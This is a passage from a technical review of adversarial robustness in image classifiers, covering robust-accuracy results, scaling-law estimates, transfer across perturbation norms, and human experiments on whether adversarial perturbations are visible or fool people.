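| 90% synthetic images instead of none | ViT-B/2 | 56.9% | 73.8% |
| Larger network | ViT-B/2 to ViT-L/2 | 71.3% | 72.2% |
| Three times as much training | ViT-B/2 | 71.3% | 72.5% |
| Larger network and five times as much training | ViT-B/2 to ViT-L/2 | 71.3% | 75.0% |
| TRADES weight (1/λ) of 3 instead of 5 | ViT-B/2 | 71.0% | 71.3% |
| Smooth activation function (GELU) instead of ReLU | ResNet-18 | 47.8% | 49.1% |
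| MeanSparse after training | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.7% | 75.3% |

The first row was measured with PGD, the GELU row with AutoAttack's PGD, and the other rows with the full AutoAttack. Combining a larger network with longer training gained more than the sum of their separate gains, although the combined run was also longer than the run that tested training time alone. The extra gain fits the usual pattern that large networks need more training to use their capacity.

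Better loss functions mattered more in the early years. In 2019, the TRADES loss raised accuracy under PGD attack by almost ten points. When Wu and colleagues varied the TRADES weight between 2 and 6, robust accuracy changed by only 0.6 points, while clean accuracy changed by 2.1.

### The price in clean accuracy

Robust networks make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. To measure this cost, Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of all 186 robust networks on four RobustBench lists with that of standard networks. One comparison used the best standard network on record, and another used a standard network with the same or a similar architecture. The gaps below are in percentage points:

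| Test | Best standard network | Mean gap to it | Mean gap to a matched architecture | Same, exact matches only | Ten most robust networks, gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 99.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 99.5% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 96.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 91.0% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

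The matched comparison better isolates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the best standard networks often have better architectures. Bunzel matched 184 networks, but had to use a related architecture for 94 of them. The WideResNet-70-16, for instance, is paired with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which reaches 95.34% accuracy. A standard WideResNet-70-16 might do better, so adversarial training may lower accuracy by more than this comparison shows. The mismatch probably explains why the most robust L2 network appears to beat its standard counterpart by 0.17 points.

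The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk as robustness has risen. The average clean accuracy of new robust networks rose from 87% in 2019 to 91% in 2024 on CIFAR-10, and from 63% to 77% on ImageNet. Wu and colleagues' transformer is 3.7 points below the best standard CIFAR-10 network, a smaller gap than any of the 98 networks on the L-infinity list has. More training data can improve both clean and robust accuracy, so today's gaps do not reflect a fixed trade-off between them. The gap on CIFAR-100 is still very large, and even the most robust network on that dataset misclassifies a quarter of the unaltered images.

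### A formula for robust accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to estimate how much further larger networks and more images could help by using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs that predict the result of larger ones. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, using TRADES and a budget of 8/255. Seven versions of the image generator produced images of different quality.

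They measured that quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. An FID of 0 means that the measure finds no difference, and their best generator scored 1.65. Their main formula has three terms:

loss = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third, E, is the loss that remains however large both become. With perfect synthetic images, the fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89 and E = 0.48. Worse images have a higher FID, which multiplies E by (1 + FID)^0.16 and B by (1 + FID)^−0.28. The remaining loss is therefore higher, and adding images reduces the loss by less.

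The loss here is the TRADES loss on test images. Bartoldson and colleagues converted it to robust accuracy with a straight line fitted to their runs:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

The exponents are small, so progress is slow. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. The table below applies the formula to the WideResNet-94-16, which saw 500 million images during training, and to three hypothetical cases:

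| | WideResNet-94-16 | Same image quality, no limit on size | Perfect images, 10³⁰ operations | Perfect images, no limit on size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 366 million | unlimited | 3 trillion | unlimited |
| Training images | 500 million | unlimited | 45 trillion | unlimited |
| Network term | 0.06 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Data term | 0.08 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Floor | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
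| Predicted robust accuracy | 73.7% | 83.7% | 88.7% | 89.8% |

The last column shows the plateau near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues report. It is close to their estimate of human accuracy on the same attacked images, which comes from a study of three people. The team estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. That is several hundred million times the computation used to train the WideResNet-94-16.

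Adversarial training is part of the reason for the heavy computation, because each update with a ten-step attack and the TRADES loss takes about nine times as much as an ordinary update.

The formula is useful at scales close to the tested ones. The WideResNet-94-16 was larger than any network used in the fit, and the prediction for it is within about a point of the measured 73.71%. The formula predicts accuracy under a PGD attack that usually gives results about one point higher than AutoAttack, so the match is less exact than it looks in the table. The 500 million images also included repeats. The scaling laws also showed that the previous record network, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same computation, reached 71.59%, about a point better than the previous record.

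### How firm is the plateau?

The plateau depends partly on the formula chosen. Any formula with a constant third term has a floor, and the experiments only determine its height. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a formula that treats image quality differently, and its floor is a loss of 0.52, or about 87% accuracy. A third method fitted a simple power law, which has no floor, to the best loss at each level of computation. For existing generators and 10²⁵ operations, far fewer than 10³⁰, it predicts a loss of 0.50 (88% robust accuracy), while the main formula predicts 0.61 (80%).

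The extrapolation also assumes that the straight-line relationship between loss and accuracy holds well past the range in which the networks were tested. It assumes that a generator could reach an FID of 0 and that the measured effect of image quality would continue down to that point. Most importantly, it keeps the architecture and training method fixed. 10³⁰ is therefore the compute needed to scale up the 2024 method, and a better method could need far less.

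Later results show modest improvements of this kind. According to the main formula, raising the WideResNet-94-16 from 73.7% to 75.3% by scaling alone would take about four times the computation. MeanSparse made that improvement with a single pass through the training images, if its gain is real. Wu and colleagues got most of it by switching to a transformer. Both results suggest that the formula's constants describe WideResNets trained in one particular way.

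Neither result tests the plateau, because 75% is still well below even the 84% ceiling for existing generators. The lack of new leaderboard entries since 2024 isn't evidence of a limit either. It would be if researchers had tried much larger training runs and seen no improvement.

There is better evidence that adding computation without new data eventually stops helping. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) trained three models for longer and longer on a fixed CIFAR-10 dataset, and both clean accuracy and certified robust accuracy levelled off. Bartoldson and colleagues used a different measure from certified accuracy, but this result also points to a shortage of data.

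### Beyond the training budget

A network's resistance declines gradually beyond the perturbation budget used in training. The robust ResNet-18 of Amini and colleagues, trained at 8/255, kept 37.5% accuracy at 10/255, 28.1% at 12/255 and 12.0% at 16/255. The standard version's accuracy was already zero at 4/255.

An obvious next step is to train at 16/255. The much stronger attacks would create two difficulties. The first is that the network may learn to ignore the image. A network that gives each of ten classes a 10% probability has a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 on every image, whatever the attacker does. If the attacks push the average loss above that level, the network can lower its loss by making these uniform predictions instead. Some of the very small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on MNIST digits, with a budget of 0.3, gave every image the same label. A larger budget makes this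 outcome more likely, and a network needs more capacity to avoid it.

The second difficulty is that adversarial training keeps the original label however much the attack changes the picture. Bartoldson and colleagues show a training image of a horse that, after a ten-step attack at 8/255, could pass for a dog. Training then penalises the network for classifying it as a dog. Doubling the budget lets the attacker produce more such images, so a defender who trains at 16/255 would probably have to remove or relabel some of them. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing them even at 8/255.

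### From one norm to another

Training against one kind of perturbation gives uneven protection against others. Scionis and colleagues took networks trained in different norms and tested each on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with the budget for each norm in the heading. The first two networks are both ResNet-18s from the same research group, so they make the fairest comparison.

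| Norm used in training | L1, 12 | L2, 0.5 | L-infinity, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 5.3% | 65.7% | 57.6% |
| L2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| L1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| L1, L2 and L-infinity together | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |
| L0 (a limited number of changes) | 0.2% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

Resistance to L-infinity attacks carries over fairly well to L2 but hardly at all to L1, partly because the budgets differ in how much they let a single value change. An L2 perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 2.3/255, well inside the L-infinity budget of 8/255. An L1 budget of 12 lets the attacker change 12 values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone. Training at 8/255 never changes any single value by that much.

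The L2 network performs best overall of the five. Its lowest score is 43.1%, while the network trained on all three norms together falls to 35.5% in L-infinity. That network comes from a different research group, so its lower scores don't show that training on several norms is a mistake in general.

On ImageNet, networks trained against attacks in the same norm can have similar accuracy under those attacks but differ greatly under attacks in other norms. Scionis and colleagues tested two networks trained against L-infinity attacks. Under L-infinity attacks with a budget of 4/255, they kept 45.2% and 46.0% accuracy. Under L2 attacks with a budget of 3, the first kept 6.5% and the second 27.5%. Under L1 attacks with a budget of 40, they kept 8.6% and 36.0%.

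## How large must a perturbation be before people see it?

People usually miss a change of 1/255 to a photograph. At 8/255, experiments have found detection rates from 27% to more than 80%, depending on the attack, the pictures and how people viewed them. The usual research budgets, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, are at or near that size, so the changes they allow may be visible.

### Two thresholds

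The detection threshold is the perturbation size at which people can tell that someone has altered an image. The label-change threshold is the size at which people stop giving the image its original label. Coarse grain added across a photograph of a cat is well above the first threshold and far below the second.

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reports an early experiment, with 349 online participants, on how much an attack can alter MNIST digits before people label them differently. People gave the correct label 90% of the time when the attack had altered up to 14.29% of a digit's pixels (112 of 784), and 71% of the time when it had altered more.

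Neither threshold is a single number, because the form of the perturbation matters as well as its size. On a 224-by-224 picture, an L2 budget of 20 spread evenly as noise changes each value by about 13/255, which leaves most objects easy to recognise. The same budget concentrated in one place can change every value in a 46-by-46-pixel patch by a quarter of the full range. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, note that above a budget of about 20 an attacker can fool people by pasting another object into the picture.

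People normally notice a perturbation before it changes the label they give the image, but the order can reverse if they never see the original. Someone shown only the attacked horse that could pass for a dog might call it a dog without suspecting a change. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) studied a weaker effect, in which a subtle perturbation sways people's judgements of an image.

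### How psychologists measure detection

Asking people whether they can see a change is unreliable because some say yes at the slightest suspicion and others only when they are certain. Psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, has two standard ways to address this problem.

One is forced choice. The experimenter shows an original and an altered image, and the participant has to pick the altered one, even by guessing. If a person sees the change with probability s and otherwise guesses, then

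probability of a correct answer = s + (1 − s)/2

The proportion of correct answers is 50% when the change is invisible and 100% when it is obvious. Plotting this proportion against the size of the change gives an S-shaped psychometric curve. Experimenters usually set the threshold, or just noticeable difference, at 75% correct, where s = 0.5. Because the curve rises gradually, people still detect some changes below the threshold.

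The other remedy is to include unaltered images and count false alarms. Researchers then combine the two rates into a sensitivity score:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of altered images flagged) − Φ⁻¹(share of unaltered images flagged)

As in randomized smoothing, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. Suppose people flag 80% of attacked images. If they also flag 10% of unaltered ones, d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 ≈ 2.1, but if they flag 40% of unaltered ones, d′ is only 1.1.

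### What makes a perturbation easier to see

Human vision is most sensitive to patterns that repeat a few times per degree of visual angle, and much less sensitive to finer ones. (A degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length.) The visibility of a perturbation therefore depends on the displayed size of the image. If a 224-pixel picture fills 8 degrees, the finest possible pattern, alternating light and dark pixels, repeats 14 times per degree. A CIFAR-10 picture enlarged to the same size has only 4 pixels per degree, so its finest pattern repeats twice per degree, close to where people see best. The same picture is less than a centimetre wide on an ordinary monitor without enlargement, and its noise is much harder to see.

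Texture hides noise, an effect called contrast masking. A change that disappears in grass or fur may stand out against a clear sky. *VIP* (2025), which describes an attack on vision-language models, reports that perturbations are more visible in uniform regions and suggests that the perturbation budget should vary by region.

People find small changes more easily when they look longer or can see the original alongside. Switching between the two images in the same place helps even more, because any difference flickers. Experimenters often show a blank screen between the images to prevent this flicker.

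### Converting the budgets

Dividing an L2 budget by √n, where n is the number of values in the image, makes it comparable to an L-infinity budget. The result is the change to each value when the attacker spreads the perturbation evenly. It is also the root mean square change for a perturbation of any shape.

| Images | L2 length | Change per value | Where this size occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 | Usual L2 budget |
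| CIFAR-10 | 1.74 | 8/255 | Usual L-infinity budget, fully used |
| ImageNet | 3 | 2/255 | Common L2 budget |
| ImageNet | 6.1 | 4/255 | Usual L-infinity budget, fully used |
| ImageNet | 30 | 20/255 | Ten times the common L2 budget |

The ImageNet rows assume pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. The same L2 length is a much fainter change on a larger picture, so an L2 budget of 3 on ImageNet allows a slightly fainter change per value than a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. An L2 budget of 30 on ImageNet allows noise of about 20/255 per value, which most people would see.

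### Experiments with L-infinity attacks

The largest of these experiments is in Redgrave and Czajka's *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025). They showed 330 people photographs of birds, 224 pixels wide, one at a time, and asked whether each was perturbed. Every participant judged 50 images: ten photographs, each shown unaltered and with attacks of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

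In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 people saw high-resolution face photographs next to the originals and said which one was perturbed or that both were the same. These perturbations were designed to disrupt image generators rather than classifiers.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested perturbations made to fool vision-language models. Ten groups of participants sorted 50 images, half of them attacked, into "perturbed" and "clean".

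| Images | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, shown singly | Mostly missed | More than half detected | More than 80% | Not tested |
| Faces, beside the original | Not tested | 35% | 60.8% | 88.3% |
| Attacks on vision-language models, shown singly | Not tested | Not tested | 27.4% | 42% |

The bird experiment probably overstates how easily people would notice an attack in ordinary life. Participants had seen examples of perturbed images, four fifths of the test images were perturbed, and each bird appeared five times, so they could compare images from memory.

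Some of the 35% score for faces at 4/255 may reflect real detections. The paper treats it as chance performance because there were three possible answers, but "both the same" was never correct, so a person who saw no difference and said so would score zero.

In the third experiment, when the budget was 8/255, participants caught fewer attacks and mistook more clean images for attacked ones, so they may have been doing little better than guessing. The type of attack also mattered. In a follow-up, ten people looked at 40 images attacked at 16/255 and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% from each of two others. These percentages show how visible the attacks were relative to each other, not how often people would detect them, because everyone had to pick half the images.

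People do little better than chance at spotting smaller changes in short views. Guo and colleagues showed 50 people pairs of images for a tenth of a second each and asked whether the two were identical. With an L2 perturbation of 1, about 0.7/255 per value, people were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 97.4% of the time on pairs of completely different pictures, so they were paying attention.

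At the other extreme, six US election security experts looked at physical copies of attacked images for *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026). By majority vote, they judged a perturbation of 16/255 imperceptible. The panel was small and gave opinions without a forced choice, but the result suggests that a change people can see on a screen may be hard to see elsewhere.

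### Are 8/255 and 4/255 invisible?

For photographs of ImageNet size, a perturbation of 4/255 appears to be near the detection threshold. People looking for changes found more than half of the attacked bird photographs at that level, but someone glancing at single photographs would probably miss many of the attacks. At 8/255, a careful viewer will often notice a standard attack.

None of these experiments used CIFAR-10 images, so they don't settle whether people can see an 8/255 perturbation in them. The calculation above suggests that people would often see it in an enlarged picture, where each pixel becomes a visible block, and less often at the original size. The result of an experiment would therefore be hard to interpret without the displayed size.

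Some papers avoid human tests by using a cut-off in the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of the average change:

PSNR = −20 · log₁₀(root mean square change)

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* requires more than 40 decibels for a perturbation to count as invisible, while *Empirical analysis of adversarial robustness in 3D Gaussian Splatting* calls 30 decibels the commonly accepted threshold. Changing every value by 2/255 gives 42 decibels, 4/255 gives 36 and 8/255 gives 30.1. Only 2/255 meets the 40-decibel threshold. All three meet the 30-decibel threshold, but people spotted more than 80% of the birds attacked at 8/255.

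Attacks can fool standard networks on most images with changes that people rarely notice. The best robust networks raise the typical minimum perturbation on ImageNet to a little above 4/255, which is about where a careful viewer starts to notice. Smaller perturbations still work on many images.

### Why norms are a poor measure of visibility

A norm compares two pictures value by value and doesn't measure how different they look. Hardly anyone would notice if a 224-by-224 colour photograph were shifted sideways by one pixel. If neighbouring pixels typically differ by 10% of the brightness range, the L2 size of that change is 0.1 × √(224 × 224 × 3) ≈ 39, about 13 times the common budget of 3. The L-infinity size can be close to 1, because a single value may change by nearly the whole range across a sharp edge.

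A slight colour change gives a similar result. Lowering every blue value by 5% of the range produces a perturbation with an L2 size of 0.05 × 224 = 11.2 and an L-infinity size of about 13/255, more than three times the usual ImageNet budget. Without the original for comparison, a viewer would probably think the picture was an ordinary photograph taken in slightly warmer light.

*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that removing a few important edges can change how an image looks while barely affecting its norm.

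A perturbation's norm can be a poor guide to its visibility even when all the perturbations are noise. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, looked through a few hundred attacked ImageNet pictures and estimated when the changes became visible. They put the L-infinity threshold at about 15/255 for the sign attack, which changes every value by the same amount, and at about 100/255 for the optimiser of Szegedy and colleagues, which concentrates its changes on the object. The large difference between the two attacks is more informative than either number, because these were the researchers' own rough impressions and the later experiments suggest that 15/255 is too high for people looking for changes.

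*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) reports a controlled laboratory test of this. Eighteen people compared 360 attacked pictures, made from 12 ImageNet photographs using six attacks at five strengths, with the originals and rated how visible the changes were on a five-point scale. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with L-infinity, 0.91 with L2 and 0.98 with the best of 15 measures of image quality. The high correlation for L2 is limited evidence that it predicts visibility in general, because the perturbations ranged from invisible to extreme, all six attacks added noise, and the experiment included no shifts or colour changes, where L2 does worst.

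### Perceptual distances

A perceptual distance is a formula meant to match how different two images look to people. An older one, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the brightness, contrast and structure of corresponding regions, and equals 1 for identical images. The most widely used newer one is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. To compute it:

1. Run both images through an image classifier, such as AlexNet, and record the outputs of its layers.
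2. Scale the outputs at each position to length 1, and adjust for the size of each layer.
3. Join all the outputs for image x into one long list, φ(x), and measure the Euclidean distance between the two lists: d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖.

The original version of LPIPS also gives some outputs more weight than others, using weights fitted to human judgements.

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tested LPIPS on seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths, using photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Online participants saw two images for one second each, separated by a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and said whether the images were the same. They called only 4.1% of identical pairs different. LPIPS computed with AlexNet correlated at 0.94 with the share of attacked pairs that participants called different. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS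 matched participants' answers better than L2 did.

Other experiments were less favourable. A behavioural study in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) concluded that no pixel norm fits human perception, and neither do SSIM or distances computed from a deep network. In *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), the most consistent of 15 automatic measures rarely correlated above 0.3 with people's ratings of individual attacked images. The results disagree partly because Laidlaw's figure compares averages over many images for each attack and strength, which removes most of the variation between pictures. LPIPS may therefore be good for comparing attacks but poor at predicting whether people will notice a change in a particular picture.

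LPIPS is also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because it relies on a neural network. The German AI organisation appliedAI compared attacked images with images carrying perturbations computed for other pictures. The two kinds looked similar, but LPIPS gave the attacked images larger distances when it used the same type of network that the attack had targeted. Using a different network mostly solved the problem for PGD, but not for attacks that limit how far brightness moves across the image.

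Perceptual distances are still useful for comparing an attack with familiar edits. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average LPIPS distance of 0.067 for attacks at 8/255. Cropping two pixels and resizing the picture gave 0.074, and saving it again as a high-quality JPEG gave 0.006. The paper does not call the perturbations invisible, since some were visible on close inspection. *RAID* (2025) measured 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255 on a different set of images. It also does not call any of these budgets imperceptible.

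An attacker can lower the measured perceptual distance by spreading the perturbation out. L1 attacks tend to change a few values a lot. When *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) limited the change to any one value to 4/255, the median LPIPS distance of one such attack on ImageNet fell by 68%. The lower distance may or may not make the attack harder for people to see.

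### Training against a perceptual distance

Laidlaw and colleagues also used LPIPS as the budget for adversarial training. The min-max objective stays the same, except that the attacker may now use any image within a given LPIPS distance. Their main attack maximises

(highest other score − correct score) − λ · max(0, LPIPS distance − ε)

The second term penalises images outside the budget. The attack starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by ten whenever the result is outside the budget. If the final image is still outside, the attack moves it back inside. Training uses a faster version with a single rising λ and no final correction.

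The table shows accuracy on the photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. The researchers chose budgets that made the attacks about equally visible. The spatial attack moves pixels slightly, and the JPEG attack changes the numbers stored in a compressed image file. A standard network was 89.1% accurate without an attack, 2.4% accurate under the colour attack, and 0% accurate under each of the others.

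| Training | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | Spatial | Colour | All five | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| LPIPS | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

"All five" is the share of images that survive all five attacks listed before it. Training with LPIPS raised this share from 12.3% to 32.5%, although the network had trained against none of the five. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the gain to LPIPS assigning similar distances to attacks that are about equally visible. A spatial or colour attack can move an image so far in L2 distance that a budget large enough to include it would ruin the training.

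LPIPS gives the defender a more suitable target because it better describes what people can see, but the network trained with it was still far from robust. The strongest LPIPS attack reduced its accuracy to 2.4%, and the network was less accurate on unaltered images than any of the others.

### Attacks outside the usual budgets

Attackers can also ignore norms and try to make changes that look natural. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) tested one attack that changed colours and another that changed textures. Online workers saw an attacked picture and its original together for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the attacked picture 47.6% of the time for the colour attack and 43.3% for the texture attack, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart.

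*SSTA* (2023) moved pixels slightly instead of changing their values. More than 20 people compared attacked ImageNet pictures with the originals for up to 100 seconds each, and judged about 89% of the attacked pictures to be unmodified. An attack can also confine its changes to a small patch. In *IAP* (2025), the patch was designed to be inconspicuous, and 28 people with a background in machine learning found it only 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for an earlier type of patch.

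The most careful test of such attacks gave the opposite result. Fazlija and colleagues had 346 people rate images from six attacks against an adversarially trained ImageNet network. Each participant rated 50 real and 50 attacked images, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). An attack counted as imperceptible if its images' average rating was within 0.2 points of the average for real images.

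| Attack | Method | Success against the network | Average rating, attacked | Average rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Shifts the colours of the whole image | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Recolours regions | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF | Recolours objects with typical colours | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DA | Edits the image inside a diffusion model | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Samples altered images that keep the original's meaning | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
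| ACA | Searches a diffusion model for similar images | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

Every attack missed the 0.2-point margin by far, including cAdv, the colour attack whose images people could hardly tell from real photographs in the 2019 experiment. The results may differ because participants were asked different questions in the two experiments, and those in the later one had just practised spotting recoloured pictures. Fazlija and colleagues suggest another reason, that a robust network may require larger changes than the undefended networks in earlier work. If so, adversarial training against small L-infinity changes also makes some colour attacks easier to see. Testing this directly would require running the same attack on both kinds of network and showing the results to the same people. AdvPP, the hardest attack to see, fooled the network on only 8.1% of images, while NCF fooled it on 92.2%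 and received the lowest ratings.

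## Do perturbations that fool a robust network also fool people?

Some do. An image that fools a standard network usually looks like the original with some noise added, and people still name the object correctly. Attacks on robust networks tend to add parts of another object, and a large enough perturbation changes what most people see. Standard tests still count the network's new answer as a mistake in these cases.

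### Altered digits

Mądry and colleagues published several MNIST digits that PGD had altered, within an L2 budget of 4, to fool their robust network. That budget is enough to turn 16 pixels from black to white. They remarked that people would misread such digits too, though they didn't test anyone. Tsipras and colleagues saw new objects appear in attacked photographs. They also blended each original with its attacked version in varying proportions, which, with robust networks, gave a smooth series of plausible pictures leading from one class to another. Their L2 budget for ImageNet photographs was 40, and they noted that changes this large can alter an image's true class.

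Other attacks on digits showed that meaningful-looking perturbations are weak evidence that a network recognizes images the way people do. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the L-infinity limit and fooled the digit network of Mądry and colleagues with changes that were hard to see. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) argued that no existing MNIST network had adversarial perturbations that were both large and meaningful to people. PGD had apparently produced convincing new digits but failed to find much subtler changes that also worked.

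### Photographs altered with robust networks

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) measured how such perturbations affect people. They used four versions of ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network: one standard and three adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They ran PGD on each version to alter photographs of animals from nine groups, such as dogs, fish and insects, with attack budgets from 0.1 to 50. Some attacks only had to make the network give a wrong answer, while others had to make it give a particular label.

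The 119 online participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of the nine labels. Gaziv and colleagues corrected the results for inattention, which they measured with pictures of plain circles and triangles. The table shows the results for changes to the photograph with an L2 length of 30.

| Change to the photograph | Answers other than the original label | Answers matching the attacker's chosen label |
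|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | |
| Random noise | 13.4% | |
| Attack on the standard network | Little effect | No effect |
| Blend with a photograph of the chosen class | | No effect |
| Attack on the network trained at 3 | About 90% | About 60% |

The noise result shows that a visible change of this size, about 20/255 per value, doesn't by itself stop people from recognising the animal. Mixing in another photograph doesn't stop them either, because the budget allows too little of it. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a change of length 30 towards the second gives a blend with only about 23% of it.

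Attacks also affected people much less when the network's training budget was 1 than when it was 3 or 10. At budgets of 3 and 10, more than 10% of people's answers matched the attacker's chosen label once the perturbation reached a length of 9 and 11, respectively. Blending reached that rate only at a length of 47. A length of 9 corresponds to about 6/255 per value, which lies between the usual budgets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

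The supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, reports a test of several viewing times with a perturbation length of 20. The share of changed answers was about the same when people saw the images for 800 milliseconds as when they saw them for 200. The attack also worked on other kinds of starting picture. Answers matched the chosen label 55% of the time for pictures collected from the internet and social media, and 70% of the time when the attack started from pure noise.

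These results don't show whether the attack fooled people or turned the picture into one of a different object. A budget of 30 is well above the level of about 20 at which an attacker can fool people by pasting in another object. If most people now see a fish where there was a dog, "fish" may be the right label, in which case neither they nor a network that gave the same answer made a mistake.

### Attacks on standard networks

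Perturbations computed on standard networks affect people far less, although careful experiments can detect an effect. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed an attack to transfer to people. They attacked ten networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also gave each network an initial layer that blurred the outer parts of the picture, as the eye does away from the centre of gaze.

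The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by patterns of random black and white squares, and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The attack could change each pixel value by up to 32/255. Participants also saw pictures with the same perturbation flipped upside down. Flipping keeps the amount and texture of the noise but breaks its alignment with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while upright ones succeeded on 57% to 89%.

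People made more mistakes with the upright perturbations. Veerabadran and colleagues, whose team included all seven of the original researchers, put the increase at four to nine percentage points. In another test, Elsayed and colleagues showed people a picture of neither a cat nor a dog, such as an aeroplane, and made them choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the attacker's label more often than chance, so the perturbation carried some information about the class and didn't merely spoil the picture.

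The effect nearly disappeared when people had no time limit. Elsayed and colleagues reported that people then generally gave the original label. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test without a limit, people mislabelled 13.5% of the pictures with upright perturbations and 8.9% of those with upside-down ones. They acknowledged that the upright perturbations might have caused more errors by covering important parts of the animals.

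Veerabadran and colleagues then looked for a bias too small to change anyone's label. They made two altered versions of one photograph, for example by pushing an omelette towards "cat" in one and towards "truck" in the other. People chose which version was more cat-like, with no time limit. Asking about cats kept the omelette itself from deciding the answer. Other participants answered more ordinary questions, such as which of two altered cats looked more like a cat. Each of the three experiments had about 390 participants and used budgets from 2/255 to 16/255.

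In the experiment with two target classes, people made the choice that the attack was designed to produce about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They chose differently from the same pair when the question changed from "cat" to "truck", so they weren't just picking the more distorted picture. At 2/255, people made the intended choice 52% of the time, while a network that the attackers had not used made it 85.3% of the time. The bias is real but tiny, and people still made few mistakes when labelling single pictures attacked at 16/255.

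A related dispute concerns more obvious alterations. Zhou and Firestone, in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), found that people could often work out which wrong label a network had given. Their pictures included digits with up to 14% of the pixels changed and photographs with a small altered patch. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers disputed this in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). They found that agreement between people and networks was weak, varied greatly between people and images, and dropped to near chance when they controlled for the choice of images and answer options. People were apparently making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

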